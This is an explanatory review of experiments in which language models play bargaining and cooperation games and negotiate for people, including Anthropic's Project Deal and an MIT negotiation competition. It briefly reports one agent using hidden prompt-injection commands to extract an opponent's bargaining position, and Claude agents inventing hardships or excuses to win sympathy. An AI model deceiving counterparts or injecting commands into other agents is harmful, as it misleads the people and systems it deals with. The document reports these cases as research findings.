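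Groups of Bayesian agents gained the most, even though the agents usually asked for more chips than they offered and the other players often refused. Such an agent might not do as well among people. Every group contained only one kind of player, and Bayesian agents accept any trade that leaves them even slightly better off. People might refuse a trade that gave them a few cents and the agent several dollars, and the program's calculations didn't account for that.

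Some evidence from negotiations between humans and AI agents is more favourable to the agents. Fu and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Chen and Huang in which human retailers negotiated wholesale prices and quantities with language models acting as suppliers. The results mostly resembled those of negotiations between people, but the models obtained higher prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers.

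### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

An agent as generous as GPT-4o was may encourage people to exploit it. The best-known evidence, from before ChatGPT, is *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021), which reports nine online experiments with small stakes. In one, where each point was worth 2 cents, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player to decide. The second player then chose between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player got nothing.

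When the first player had trusted them, 75 percent of second players chose the equal split if that player was a person, but only 34 percent did if it was an AI. Mistrust can't explain the difference, because the second players already knew that the AI had trusted them. People also didn't seem eager to beat a machine for its own sake. They cooperated with the AI almost as often as with people in another game, where failing to cooperate could leave the partner with less but would also cost the player money.

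People also felt less guilty about exploiting an AI than about exploiting a person. In a replication of the trust game, they still exploited the AI when they read that it earned money for an institution, which suggests they might exploit a company's agent too. But this may not hold when a particular person loses money, and the supposed AI only copied how often people had cooperated in the same game.

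Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, found a similar pattern across 162 studies. People generally trusted artificial agents about as much as humans but behaved less generously towards them. The search ended in February 2024, so the review largely missed recent work with language models.

Later experiments show that exploitation depends on the setting. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated two of the games in Japan. When the first player trusted them, 66 percent of second players shared with a person and 56 percent with an AI. This difference could be due to chance, but the samples were too small to rule out a moderate effect. Japanese participants who exploited an AI also felt guiltier than Americans who did. That guilt could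 help explain why people in Osaka were reluctant to hurt GPT's beneficiary. The Osaka participants still offered GPT less than they offered humans, so the findings don't mean that people in Japan treat the two alike.

Similar rates of cooperation can also hide different motives. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024) reports that people cooperated 52 percent of the time with humans and 49 percent with AI, not a reliable difference. But people who refused to cooperate with an AI were more likely to be exploiting a partner they expected to cooperate than people who refused to cooperate with a human. In groups, cooperation may depend on whether people can tell who did what. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) finds that when players receive only anonymous feedback about the group as a whole, the group's behaviour predicts cooperation, but whether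 partners are labelled human or AI does not.

Conversation and repeated dealings seem to protect an agent better. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in a laboratory, most of them against GPT-5.2. In each round, each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player got nothing and the other got 37. After every round, there was an 80 percent chance of another.

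Without chatting, people cooperated with GPT 49 percent of the time. A single chat before the first round raised this to 84 percent, and chatting before every round added almost nothing. With a chat before every round, people cooperated at least as much with GPT as with another person. But no human pairs played without chatting, so the experiment can't show whether people who don't chat cooperate less with GPT than with one another.

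The rules also gave people a selfish reason to cooperate. GPT rarely defected first, but it punished defection for longer than people did. Against a partner that never cooperates again after a defection, defecting immediately earns 105 points on average, while steady cooperation earns 150. The second players in the trust game faced no penalty of this kind. An agent that people expect to meet again can protect itself by withholding future cooperation, but in a single encounter it must rely on their goodwill or avoid making itself vulnerable.

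Making agents more generous may not help. According to a 2026 paper by Z. Wang and colleagues, cited by Godazgar and colleagues, language-model agents overcame people's reluctance to cooperate with machines when the agents acted fairly, but not when they acted selfishly or altruistically.

Anwar and Georgalos found that people almost always kept their promises to cooperate, but carried out their threats in only about half of the cases where their partner defected. Even a threat with a one-in-two chance of being carried out should still deter an agent from defecting. Defecting in this game gains 7 points once, but if the other player then stops cooperating for good, the agent loses 13 points in each later round, or 52 in total on average.

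## How language models offer, reject and punish

In Osaka, GPT-5.4 nearly always opened by offering 40 of the 100 points. Other models have offered from about 1 percent to nearly all of the sum they had to divide, and a few words in the prompt can shift the same model's offer across most of that range. Most of the tests used versions that companies had replaced by late 2026, so each result describes the version tested.

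### Offers for itself and for a person

In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) asked six models to propose a split of 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 dollars. In half of the prompts the model had the money ("You have $10 to distribute"), and in the other half a user had it and wanted advice. The other side was either a person or another AI. They ran each combination at least 50 times per model, starting afresh each time. In a second set of prompts, the models named the lowest share that a responder should accept.

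The answers fell into three modes. In the payoff-maximising mode, which Araujo and Uhlig call "Spock mode", a model offers almost nothing and accepts almost anything. In the human-like mode, it offers something near half and refuses low offers. In the altruistic mode, it makes hyper-fair offers, which people seldom make. Most models switched between modes depending on the prompt, so the averages below don't show how much their answers varied.

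| Model | Average offer | Average minimum acceptable offer | Payoff lost when advising a person who faces a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 0.2% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 12% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 33% | 16% | 31% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 10% | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 47% | 58% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 36% | no figure |

Llama 3.3's offers changed the most depending on whom it acted for. When it played for itself, it gave another AI nearly the whole sum, but when a user asked what to offer an AI, it recommended about 3 percent. GPT-5 mini offered people about 18 percent when it played for itself and advised users to offer them about 4 percent. Testing a model only when it plays for itself can therefore poorly predict how it will treat a principal's money.

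Some models still recommended generous offers of the user's money. Mistral 7B recommended offering more than half on average, and in one reply it advised a user to keep 1 dollar and give 9 to the AI on the other side, to make acceptance as likely as possible.

The last column of the table compares what the proposer would have earned with the most they could have earned, assuming that a person accepts 25 percent or more and refuses anything less. The most a proposer could keep is therefore 75 percent. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training models to be helpful and polite makes them too generous to earn well. That explanation fits Mistral 7B, but GPT-5 mini and Gemma 3 lost nearly everything because they advised users to offer people too little, only 3 or 4 percent.

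The assumed threshold also makes fair offers look worse than they are. Someone who offers half keeps 50 instead of 75, which appears to lose a third of the possible payoff. But the equal split earned proposers more than any lower offer under the acceptance rates Yudkowsky quotes for splitting 10 dollars. By that measure, the DeepSeek model's advice to offer a person nearly half was about right, and GPT-5 mini's advice would have earned less than half as much.

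The DeepSeek model gave worse advice about bargaining with AIs. It recommended offering an AI about 10 percent, but when it played an AI responder facing a person, its minimum acceptable offer was higher. A user who followed its advice against another copy of the model would never have reached a deal.

### Whether models allow for refusal

A proposer who gives only to avoid refusal should give less in the dictator game, where the other side can't refuse, and people do give less in it. Polachek and colleagues tested ten models for the same difference, using the instructions from the high-stakes experiment in India. They added a sum of 200,000 rupees to the original four and ran each version of each game 150 times with each model.

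Only five of the ten models offered more in the ultimatum game than they gave in the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse. These were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. The other five (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Kimi K1.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) gave more in the dictator game.

Polachek and colleagues conclude that the second group didn't grasp the strategic difference between the games, but the instructions could also explain its offers. Both versions told the proposer that the lowest offer would earn the most. The ultimatum version also included a several-sentence argument that a responder who wants money will accept anything. A model that took this argument as advice would offer less in the ultimatum game, even if it understood that the responder could refuse.

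Some models resisted the argument better than people did. People who read it offered 19 percent on average, while GPT-5.1 offered 45 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 38 percent and Sonnet 4.5 37 percent. Opus 4.1 was close to people at 20 percent. DeepSeek-R1 offered 4 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro offered 2 percent.

Most of the models offered less when the prompt gave them 493 rupees of prior wealth, which had made no significant difference among people in India. All the prompts began by asking the model to respond as if it were human, and seven of the ten models offered more when the researchers repeated that request near the end. Larger sums had no consistent effect, and only Gemini 1.5 Pro offered a steadily smaller share as the sum grew.

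### What models accept, and whether they have worked it out

As responders, most models accept far lower offers than people do. GPT-5 mini's minimum was close to zero even when it was advising a user. In Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), the average minimum acceptable offer out of 100 points was 7 for OpenAI's o1, 10 for GPT-4o and 22 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with about 41 for the people in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment. So people who offer a machine less than they would offer a person are often right to expect it to accept.

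A low minimum acceptable offer could come from calculating the payoffs, and a high one from caring about fairness. Either could also come from memory, because the ultimatum game and its results appear in many of the texts that models learn from. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) separated memory from calculation by giving responders 40 points whenever they refused an offer. A responder that wants points should then refuse any offer below 40, while one that repeats the usual human result, refusing offers below about a third of the total, will accept 33 or 37.

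Bin Tareaf put the same offers, from 10 to 50 points, to twelve open models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. A model that refused an offer was guaranteed 40 points. Only one, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, refused offers of up to 37 points and accepted offers of 40 or more. Qwen3-32B refused offers of up to 30 points but accepted 33, 7 points less than it would have got by refusing. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including 10 points.

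The model that passed was also the only one trained to reason at length before answering. Because the test included only one such model, it may have passed for other reasons, and larger models might have passed without that training. For the models that failed, though, a minimum acceptable offer of about a third in the ordinary game would be a poor guide to what they would do in a market where they could get something by walking away.

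Araujo and Uhlig also judged, from their models' stated reasons, that the models did little copying of published results. Those reasons can't rule out copying, since a model may not mention what it has memorised. In one of Polachek and colleagues' transcripts, though, DeepSeek-R1 recalled that proposers in many experiments offer 30 to 40 percent, and then weighed how far below that it could safely go.

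### Does reasoning make models less generous?

Li and Shirado compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same companies. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. In the public goods game, each of four players keeps 100 points or puts them all into a project. The project doubles the points and divides them equally among the four, so a player who contributes gets back only half of their own contribution. The researchers ran 100 trials of each game with each model. In the two punishment games, the model could give up 6 points to take 30 from someone who had behaved badly.

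| Model | Given in the dictator game, out of 100 | Contributed to the project | Punished a partner who hadn't given anything back | Punished a player who took from a third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 | 96% | 13% | 98% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42 | 20% | 4% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30 | 2% | 74% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49 | 23% | 90% | 95% |
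| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28 | 0% | 79% | 100% |

The reasoning version gave less in every pair. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed least in the public goods game, contributing 99 percent of the time without extended thinking and 93 percent with it. Li and Shirado also asked GPT-4o to write out its reasoning in steps, and its contribution rate fell from 96 percent with no extra steps to 33 percent with fifteen.

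In a single round, keeping the points always earns more. The drop may therefore show that reasoning models are better at finding the highest-earning choice, which is also how the small version of DeepSeek-R1 passed Bin Tareaf's test. The prompts gave no aim besides the points, so the models had little else to reason about.

Li and Shirado's repeated game is better evidence for their view that reasoning can be short-sighted. They had groups of four models play ten rounds without telling them how long the game would last. Groups of four GPT-4o kept contributing, while groups of four o1 contributed only about 20 percent of the time and earned less than a fifth as much. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them, and GPT-4o contributed less over the rounds. A principal choosing an agent by its earnings in a mixed group would have picked o1, even though groups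 with more copies of o1 earned less.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave agents a way to deal with free riders. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups, only one of which allowed sanctions, and chose how many of 20 tokens to contribute. Each group's contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among its members. Members of the sanctioning group could then spend up to 20 further tokens on one another. Each token spent either gave the target one token as a reward or took three away as punishment.

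| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
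| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

The reasoning models, all from OpenAI, contributed less than the others. But o3-mini contributed more when the researchers set it to reason for longer. The high reasoning setting and o1-preview each had only one run, so this is weak evidence against a simple rule that more reasoning means less cooperation.

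The evidence for that rule is even weaker in newer models. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 38 games. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 39 percent of the time with or without its thinking mode. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 27 percent of the time with thinking and 29 percent without. In these models, training seems to affect cooperation more than reasoning does.

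In Affonso's study, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Opus 4.6, with GPT-5.4 at 48 percent. Some of this variation may come from the opponents, because the largest models played only against fixed strategies, such as copying the other player's last move, while most smaller models also played one another. The largest models also played each opponent only once in each game. Ultimatum offers from Anthropic's models varied less, from 40 to 50 percent of the sum.

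The last of ten rounds shows how much cooperation depends on whether the other player can still respond. Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in that round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of cases through the ninth round but never in the tenth, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also never cooperated in the tenth. People in similar games typically cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time at the end. A player who had seen only the early rounds would have had trouble telling these models apart.

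Opus 4.6 was less tolerant of defection during the game. It cooperated 93 percent of the time after its partner cooperated and less than 5 percent of the time after its partner defected. Withholding cooperation like this punishes the partner without lowering the punisher's own payoff in that round.

### Paying to punish

Models differ more in their use of costly punishment. In Li and Shirado's experiment, reasoning made all four model families less likely to punish a partner who had kept everything after the model had given. When the victim was a third player instead of the model, reasoning made OpenAI's and Google's models punish less, but DeepSeek's and Anthropic's punish slightly more.

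GPT-4o paid to punish on a stranger's behalf in 98 of 100 trials but on its own behalf in only 13. The gap could be due to who was wronged or to what the offender did, since the offences also differed. The model's own partner had merely failed to give, whereas the player who wronged the stranger had taken 30 points and destroyed another 20.

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) varied the price of punishment, which Li and Shirado had kept fixed. An observer with 10 points saw one player divide 30 points with another, in splits from 15–15 to 20–10. The observer could then reduce the divider's earnings to zero, at a cost that ranged from 0 to 9 points. In the main study, 1,017 people each made 60 such choices, and so did equal numbers of agents running GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers gave each agent the age, gender and personality scores of one human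 participant.

People punished more often as the split became more unequal and less often as the price of punishing rose. The models punished more often overall, and treated a 16–14 split almost as severely as a 20–10 split. Most of them were less sensitive to the price than people were, and GPT-3.5 punished more often when punishing was expensive. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive to the price than the other two.

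The models behaved more as if they were following a rule that any unequal split deserves punishment than as if they disliked inequality. Punishing a 16–14 split leaves the divider with nothing and the other player with 14, so the gap between them grows from 2 points to 14. An observer who wanted equal payoffs would not punish such a split.

Liu and colleagues think emotion-like states drive the models' choices. The models reported stronger feelings about unfair splits than people did, and they punished more when asked to report their feelings. But asking a model how upset it is may suggest that it ought to be upset, and it can respond to that suggestion without any state resembling anger.

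A model that punishes often in one experiment can mostly reward in another. DeepSeek-V3 punished in at least 90 percent of Li and Shirado's trials and punished more than people in Liu and colleagues' game, but it gave about twenty rewards for each punishment in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game. As an observer, o3-mini also punished more than people did, but in the repeated game it rewarded more than it punished at every reasoning setting.

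The options available to the agents probably explain much of this. In the first two experiments, a model could only punish bad behaviour or do nothing, whereas in the third it could reward generous agents instead. The more cooperative models also had little to punish in the third experiment, because hardly any of their agents contributed less than a quarter of their tokens.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues wonder whether models that favour rewards understand deterrence. But rewards have an advantage, because a reward moves one token from one agent to another, whereas a punishment destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target. At the high setting, o3-mini's contributions would have given each agent about 47.5 tokens per round if nobody had punished anyone. The agents earned 37, less than the 40 they would have earned if everyone had contributed nothing.

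### Punishment that doesn't raise contributions

People usually contribute more when others can punish them, but simulated groups often contribute less. Bin Tareaf let four agents punish one another under rules close to Fehr and Gächter's, with each point spent taking three from the target. When punishment was available, final-round contributions were lower in four of the nine models that could be compared, in the worst case by more than half of the endowment. Contributions generally fell further in models that spent more on punishment. The two models that never punished, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, contributed the same amount with or without the option.

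*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports a similar reversal. In the human experiment it simulates, the option to punish raised last-round contributions by about twelve tokens. The same option lowered the agents' last-round contributions by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens, depending on model size. Agents that contributed more also received more punishment.

That looks like the antisocial punishment in Muscat and Athens, but the agents don't seem to have been taking revenge. The punishment they received in one round had almost no link to the punishment they gave in the next. So an agent fined by another agent has even less reason than usual to assume that it gave too little or provoked anyone.

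Agents that write their own rules seem to avoid this kind of sanction. *Internal vs. External* (2026), a comparison of deliberation and evolution for multi-agent rules, describes 30 runs in which agents discussed how to govern themselves in three environments. They proposed many penalties, all of them for the system or an overseer to impose, and never proposed that one agent should bear a cost to punish another. That resembles the arrangement Guala found in small human societies, where individuals rarely bear the cost of punishment alone, although most of those societies have no overseer like the one the agents could turn to.

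### Wording, stakes and stated reasons

Small changes in how a game is presented can have larger effects than the ones these experiments set out to measure. In Bin Tareaf's repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, swapping the order of the two actions in the prompt lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points, even though the payoffs stayed the same. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 points. Affonso randomised the names and order of the options, which should make that study's results less dependent on any one arrangement.

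Some results are more robust. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the numbers in their game and rewrote it as a story, Llama 3.3 still cooperated and o1-mini still tended to free-ride. Bin Tareaf likewise found that most changes to a prompt's form had no significant effect, though about half of the changes to its content did.

None of the models stood to gain or lose real money. Offering a model 10,000 dollars only changes a number in the prompt, so it can't test whether the model would resist temptation or accept a real loss. Asking a model for advice on behalf of a user is closer to an agent's work, because the model has someone else's interests to consider. Araujo and Uhlig's results show how much that can change an offer, but their users were imaginary, so no real deal was at stake.

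The reasons models give for their offers don't make up for the missing stakes. Many of the models in Araujo and Uhlig's study still cited fairness after their offers had moved away from equal splits. Some called the ultimatum game zero-sum, though both players can end up with nothing, or justified a one-off offer with tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games. Araujo and Uhlig warn that such explanations don't show how a model arrived at its offer. Anyone checking an agent should therefore look at how its offers change when the facts change, and treat its explanations as hypotheses to test.

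Hiding the textbook structure of these tests can also make them more informative. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, argue that models may recall a cooperative strategy when a prompt ties every action to a stated payoff. In their simulation, agents harvest a shared resource that regrows, but they don't receive a payoff table. They have to learn the effects of overharvesting from their own and others' results, and they can give up some of their own payoff to punish anyone who seems to take too much. This is closer to ordinary trade, where a bargaining agent rarely knows the whole surplus. It also makes overharvesting harder to interpret, since an agent that takes too much may be selfish or may have misjudged how fast the resource regrows.

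Even a good test of one model doesn't show how another will behave. Affonso found that GPT-4o mini cooperated 50 percent of the time and GPT-5 mini 6 percent. A business that had tested GPT-4o mini as its purchasing agent and then switched to GPT-5 mini would have needed to test again before letting it deal with the same suppliers.

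## Agents bargaining and trading on people's behalf

In December 2025, 69 employees at Anthropic's San Francisco office let Claude agents bargain on their behalf, selling their belongings and spending their money. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and that the employees then handed over the goods.

### A market without people

Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Each employee had a budget of $100. The agents then posted listings on the company's Slack and haggled in ordinary English, without asking the employees for approval. They listed more than 500 items, including a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

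Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, and only one led to real exchanges. In two copies, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know about the two models until the experiment was over.

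The last column of the table gives the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance if the two models were equally good.

| Outcome | With Opus instead of Haiku | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
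| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

These price differences matter because half of the items sold for $12 or less. Someone who made five deals through Haiku lost about $13 on price alone. Anthropic warns that the estimates may be too high, because Opus may also have been better at finding good opportunities. Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but this comparison exaggerates the gap because the averages cover different mixes of items. For the same item, the estimated difference is $2.45.

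The advantage depends on the other side having a weaker agent. By these estimates, an item costs $5.13 more, about a quarter of the average price, when only the seller has Opus than when only the buyer does. If both sides switch from Haiku to Opus, the price rises by only 23 cents, so having the better model mostly shifts money from one side to the other.

There is little sign that Opus's extra deals made the market as a whole better off. The real market, where everyone had Opus, produced 186 deals. The other three averaged 199, even though two of them included Haiku agents. Opus may simply have won deals that Haiku would otherwise have made.

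### Losses that people didn't notice

Before the survey, Anthropic showed participants what their agents had bought and sold in all four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. Participants also rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for Opus deals and 4.06 for Haiku deals. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model got worse deals without noticing.

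The survey is too small to show this firmly. If two thirds of all such people preferred the Opus results, a sample of 28 would detect that preference only slightly more than a third of the time. If the two ends of the fairness scale stood for the buyer and the seller, Haiku's low selling prices would pull the average rating one way and its high buying prices would pull it the other. The average could then be close to 4 even if people had noticed both.

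Still, such losses will probably go unnoticed, because each side in a market usually knows only the price and its own limit. The same buyer paid 65 dollars for a broken folding bike when Opus represented the seller and 38 dollars when Haiku did. Suppose the seller would have accepted as little as 30 dollars and the buyer would have paid up to 80. At 38 dollars, the seller gets 8 of the 50 dollars of surplus, or 16 percent, a share that people often refuse in laboratory experiments. But this seller sees only that the price is 8 dollars above their minimum.

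People cannot punish unfairness that they don't see. If a seller doesn't know that the buyer gained $42, the buyer's agent doesn't need to offer more to avoid offending the seller. Concealment had a similar effect on proposers in Bicchieri and Chavez's coin-flip experiment.

Project Deal didn't test punishment, though. Participants had no chance to reject a deal, and their ratings had no consequences for anyone. They may also have had nothing to punish. An agent that follows the rules and bargains well may get a lopsided price without treating anybody unfairly, and these employees had knowingly joined a haggling market. They might have objected more to the inequality between agents than to the prices, and blamed Anthropic instead of the colleague they traded with.

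There were no people in the market, so only the agents could have refused a bad price. But a weaker agent may be no better than the person it represents at estimating how much the other side gains, and most models accept small shares even when they know the total.

### Instructions to bargain hard

Some of the employees wanted a tough agent, including one who asked for low opening offers when buying. But another, who would be dealing with coworkers, said "it's important to be thought of as nice and not a haggler." Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the people who asked for aggressive bargaining.

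People who gave their agents aggressive instructions sold items for about $6 more than other people did. But they had also set asking prices about $26 higher, and once Anthropic allowed for this, the difference in sale prices was no longer significant. Aggressive instructions also had no significant effect on the chance of selling an item. Buyers who gave such instructions paid 56 cents more than other buyers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

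Tough instructions may still help, despite these results. The estimate for buyers is too imprecise to rule out a saving of about 3 dollars per item, which is more than Opus saved. The models were also assigned at random but the instructions weren't, so people who gave aggressive instructions may have differed from the others in what they bought or how much they wanted it. Anthropic notes that in Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), instructions did affect how well agents bargained.

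In one of the published exchanges, from an all-Opus market, the bike's seller asked for 75 dollars and the buyer's agent offered 55. The seller's agent proposed splitting the difference, and they settled on 65. Splitting the difference can reward a tough opening, even though it sounds fair, because it divides the gap between two opening prices, not the surplus. If the buyer's agent had opened at 45 and the seller's agent had followed the same rule, the price would have been 60.

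The same buyer had asked his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it pleaded that it didn't have much even though it had advertised a budget of up to 100 dollars. Colleagues could tell that this was a joke, but a stranger might have believed it and lowered the price out of sympathy. Another agent excused a late reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was imitating a person online, and says such inventions show the risk of running agents like these without more safeguards. If people adjust what they consider fair to the other side's circumstances, an agent can get better terms by making up its circumstances.

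### Trading books

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) was a more controlled experiment. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched, haggled and made deals with one another, with the aim that everyone would go home with a book they would enjoy. Anthropic later re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions.

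In both experiments, the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. Tough bargaining had no significant effect in Project Deal. In Project Swap, agents told to be tough and unsparing did slightly better than others, according to *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relayed a *Financial Times* report. These results don't really conflict, because Project Swap's dozens of repetitions can reveal an advantage too small to detect in Project Deal's four markets. The experiments also measured different gains, with Project Deal measuring dollars and Project Swap measuring how much people liked their books.

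凤凰网 reports that some of the more cooperative agents knowingly accepted books lower in their principals' rankings so that every agent could get one. As with third-party punishment, the principals were left worse off for the sake of other people, but here they may well have approved, because those people were colleagues and the purpose of the event was for everyone to get a book. An agent that made similar concessions while buying a used car would need much clearer permission.

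The concessions may also have hurt people less than they appeared to. Participants ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared each person's ranking with the one their agent had worked out from the chat. The two rankings agreed on 61 percent of pairs, and guessing would achieve 50 percent. If that figure holds for the books that agents gave up, an agent that settled for what it thought was the worse book got its principal the better one about four times in ten. The gains of the tough agents are uncertain for the same reason.

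Anthropic calls 61 percent surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but concludes that the market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about their principals, rather than because they traded badly. In a similar case from Project Deal, an agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. A longer interview might help many principals more than tougher instructions would.

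### Warmth and dominance

A much larger experiment tested how agents' manner affects their results. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent then bargained with every other agent over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini and could walk away without a deal. The first version of the study covers about 120,000 negotiations. The published version covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

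The researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (being friendly and sympathetic) and separately for dominance (being assertive and competitive), so an agent can score high on both.

Warm agents reached agreement more often in all scenarios, and in the lease and job negotiations they also earned more overall. Those negotiations covered several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions. For example, a tenant who cares mostly about the rent can accept the landlord's preferred move-in date in return for lower rent. However, warm agents took less for themselves per deal, while dominant agents took more but created less value together with the other side.

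Whether a warm agent earns more than a colder one depends on how many more deals it closes. Suppose the warm agent reaches agreement 80 percent of the time and keeps 45 percent of the surplus in each deal, for an average of 36 percent across all negotiations. A colder agent that keeps 55 percent earns more only if it reaches agreement more than about 65 percent of the time.

Warm agents may average a smaller share because they reach agreement in difficult cases where others would have walked away, and those extra deals may be poor ones. The smaller share may therefore not be a sign of weakness, since a warm agent could do just as well as a cold one in the easy cases and still have a lower average.

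MIT Sloan reports that aggressive agents sometimes got strong terms but were also more likely to end without a deal. In the first version of the study, dominance alone had no clear effect on the rate of agreement, while warmth did. Agents may therefore lose deals by being cold rather than by being firm. A principal who wants a good price could ask for an agent that is firm about the price and friendly otherwise, although Vaccaro and colleagues found no extra benefit from combining dominance and warmth.

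People chose how warm to make their agents, so warm agents may also have differed in other ways, such as conceding more readily. All the opponents were copies of one small model from 2024. If that model responds unusually well to thanks and compliments, warmth would help less against other models.

### Tricks that work on agents

The agent that took the most for itself hid commands in its messages that got the other agent to reveal its bargaining position, a technique called prompt injection. It then met every worse offer with "How am I supposed to do that?", a question recommended by the negotiation writer Chris Voss.

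After each negotiation, the agents rated their experience, and this agent's counterparts put it in the bottom 4 percent. They could not punish it directly, but the competition's final ranking counted these ratings as well as winnings, so its author lost the top place because of the trick. An online marketplace could also use ratings to discourage agents from winning by trickery, but this would work only if the ratings reflected real harm. Agents' ratings correlated with people's at 0.54 across the measures that Vaccaro and colleagues compared, so they would be a rough guide at best.

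Following its instructions, the best all-round agent prepared before bargaining by working out its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities. It was also told to keep this analysis from the other side. It reached agreement in 81 percent of its negotiations, took more for itself than 93 percent of the agents did, and left its counterparts more satisfied than 97 percent did. So an agent can do well for its principal without leaving the other side unhappy, at least in negotiations over several issues.

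Since every agent in the competition used the same model, the results can't show how much a stronger model would gain. According to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), a newer Yale University analysis compares five leading models in 15,000 simulated negotiations, but its announcement left out the models' names and which one did best.

According to 凤凰网, Michelle Vaccaro thinks capable models could provide expert bargaining to people who lack the time to learn it or the money to hire someone, but that the gap in bargaining power could widen if the people with the most resources mostly use the strongest agents. Project Deal's prices suggest that both could happen. Haiku's users lost money only to people with a better agent, so having an agent is not enough if others have a stronger one.

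### Customers who talk a shop into losses

A selling agent does not always take advantage of the people it deals with. In an early phase of Project Vend, an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its office, a customer offered 100 dollars for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost 15 dollars online. The agent, called Claudius, replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It passed up as much as 85 dollars in profit, apparently because it failed to recognise a good deal rather than because it objected to an excessive price.

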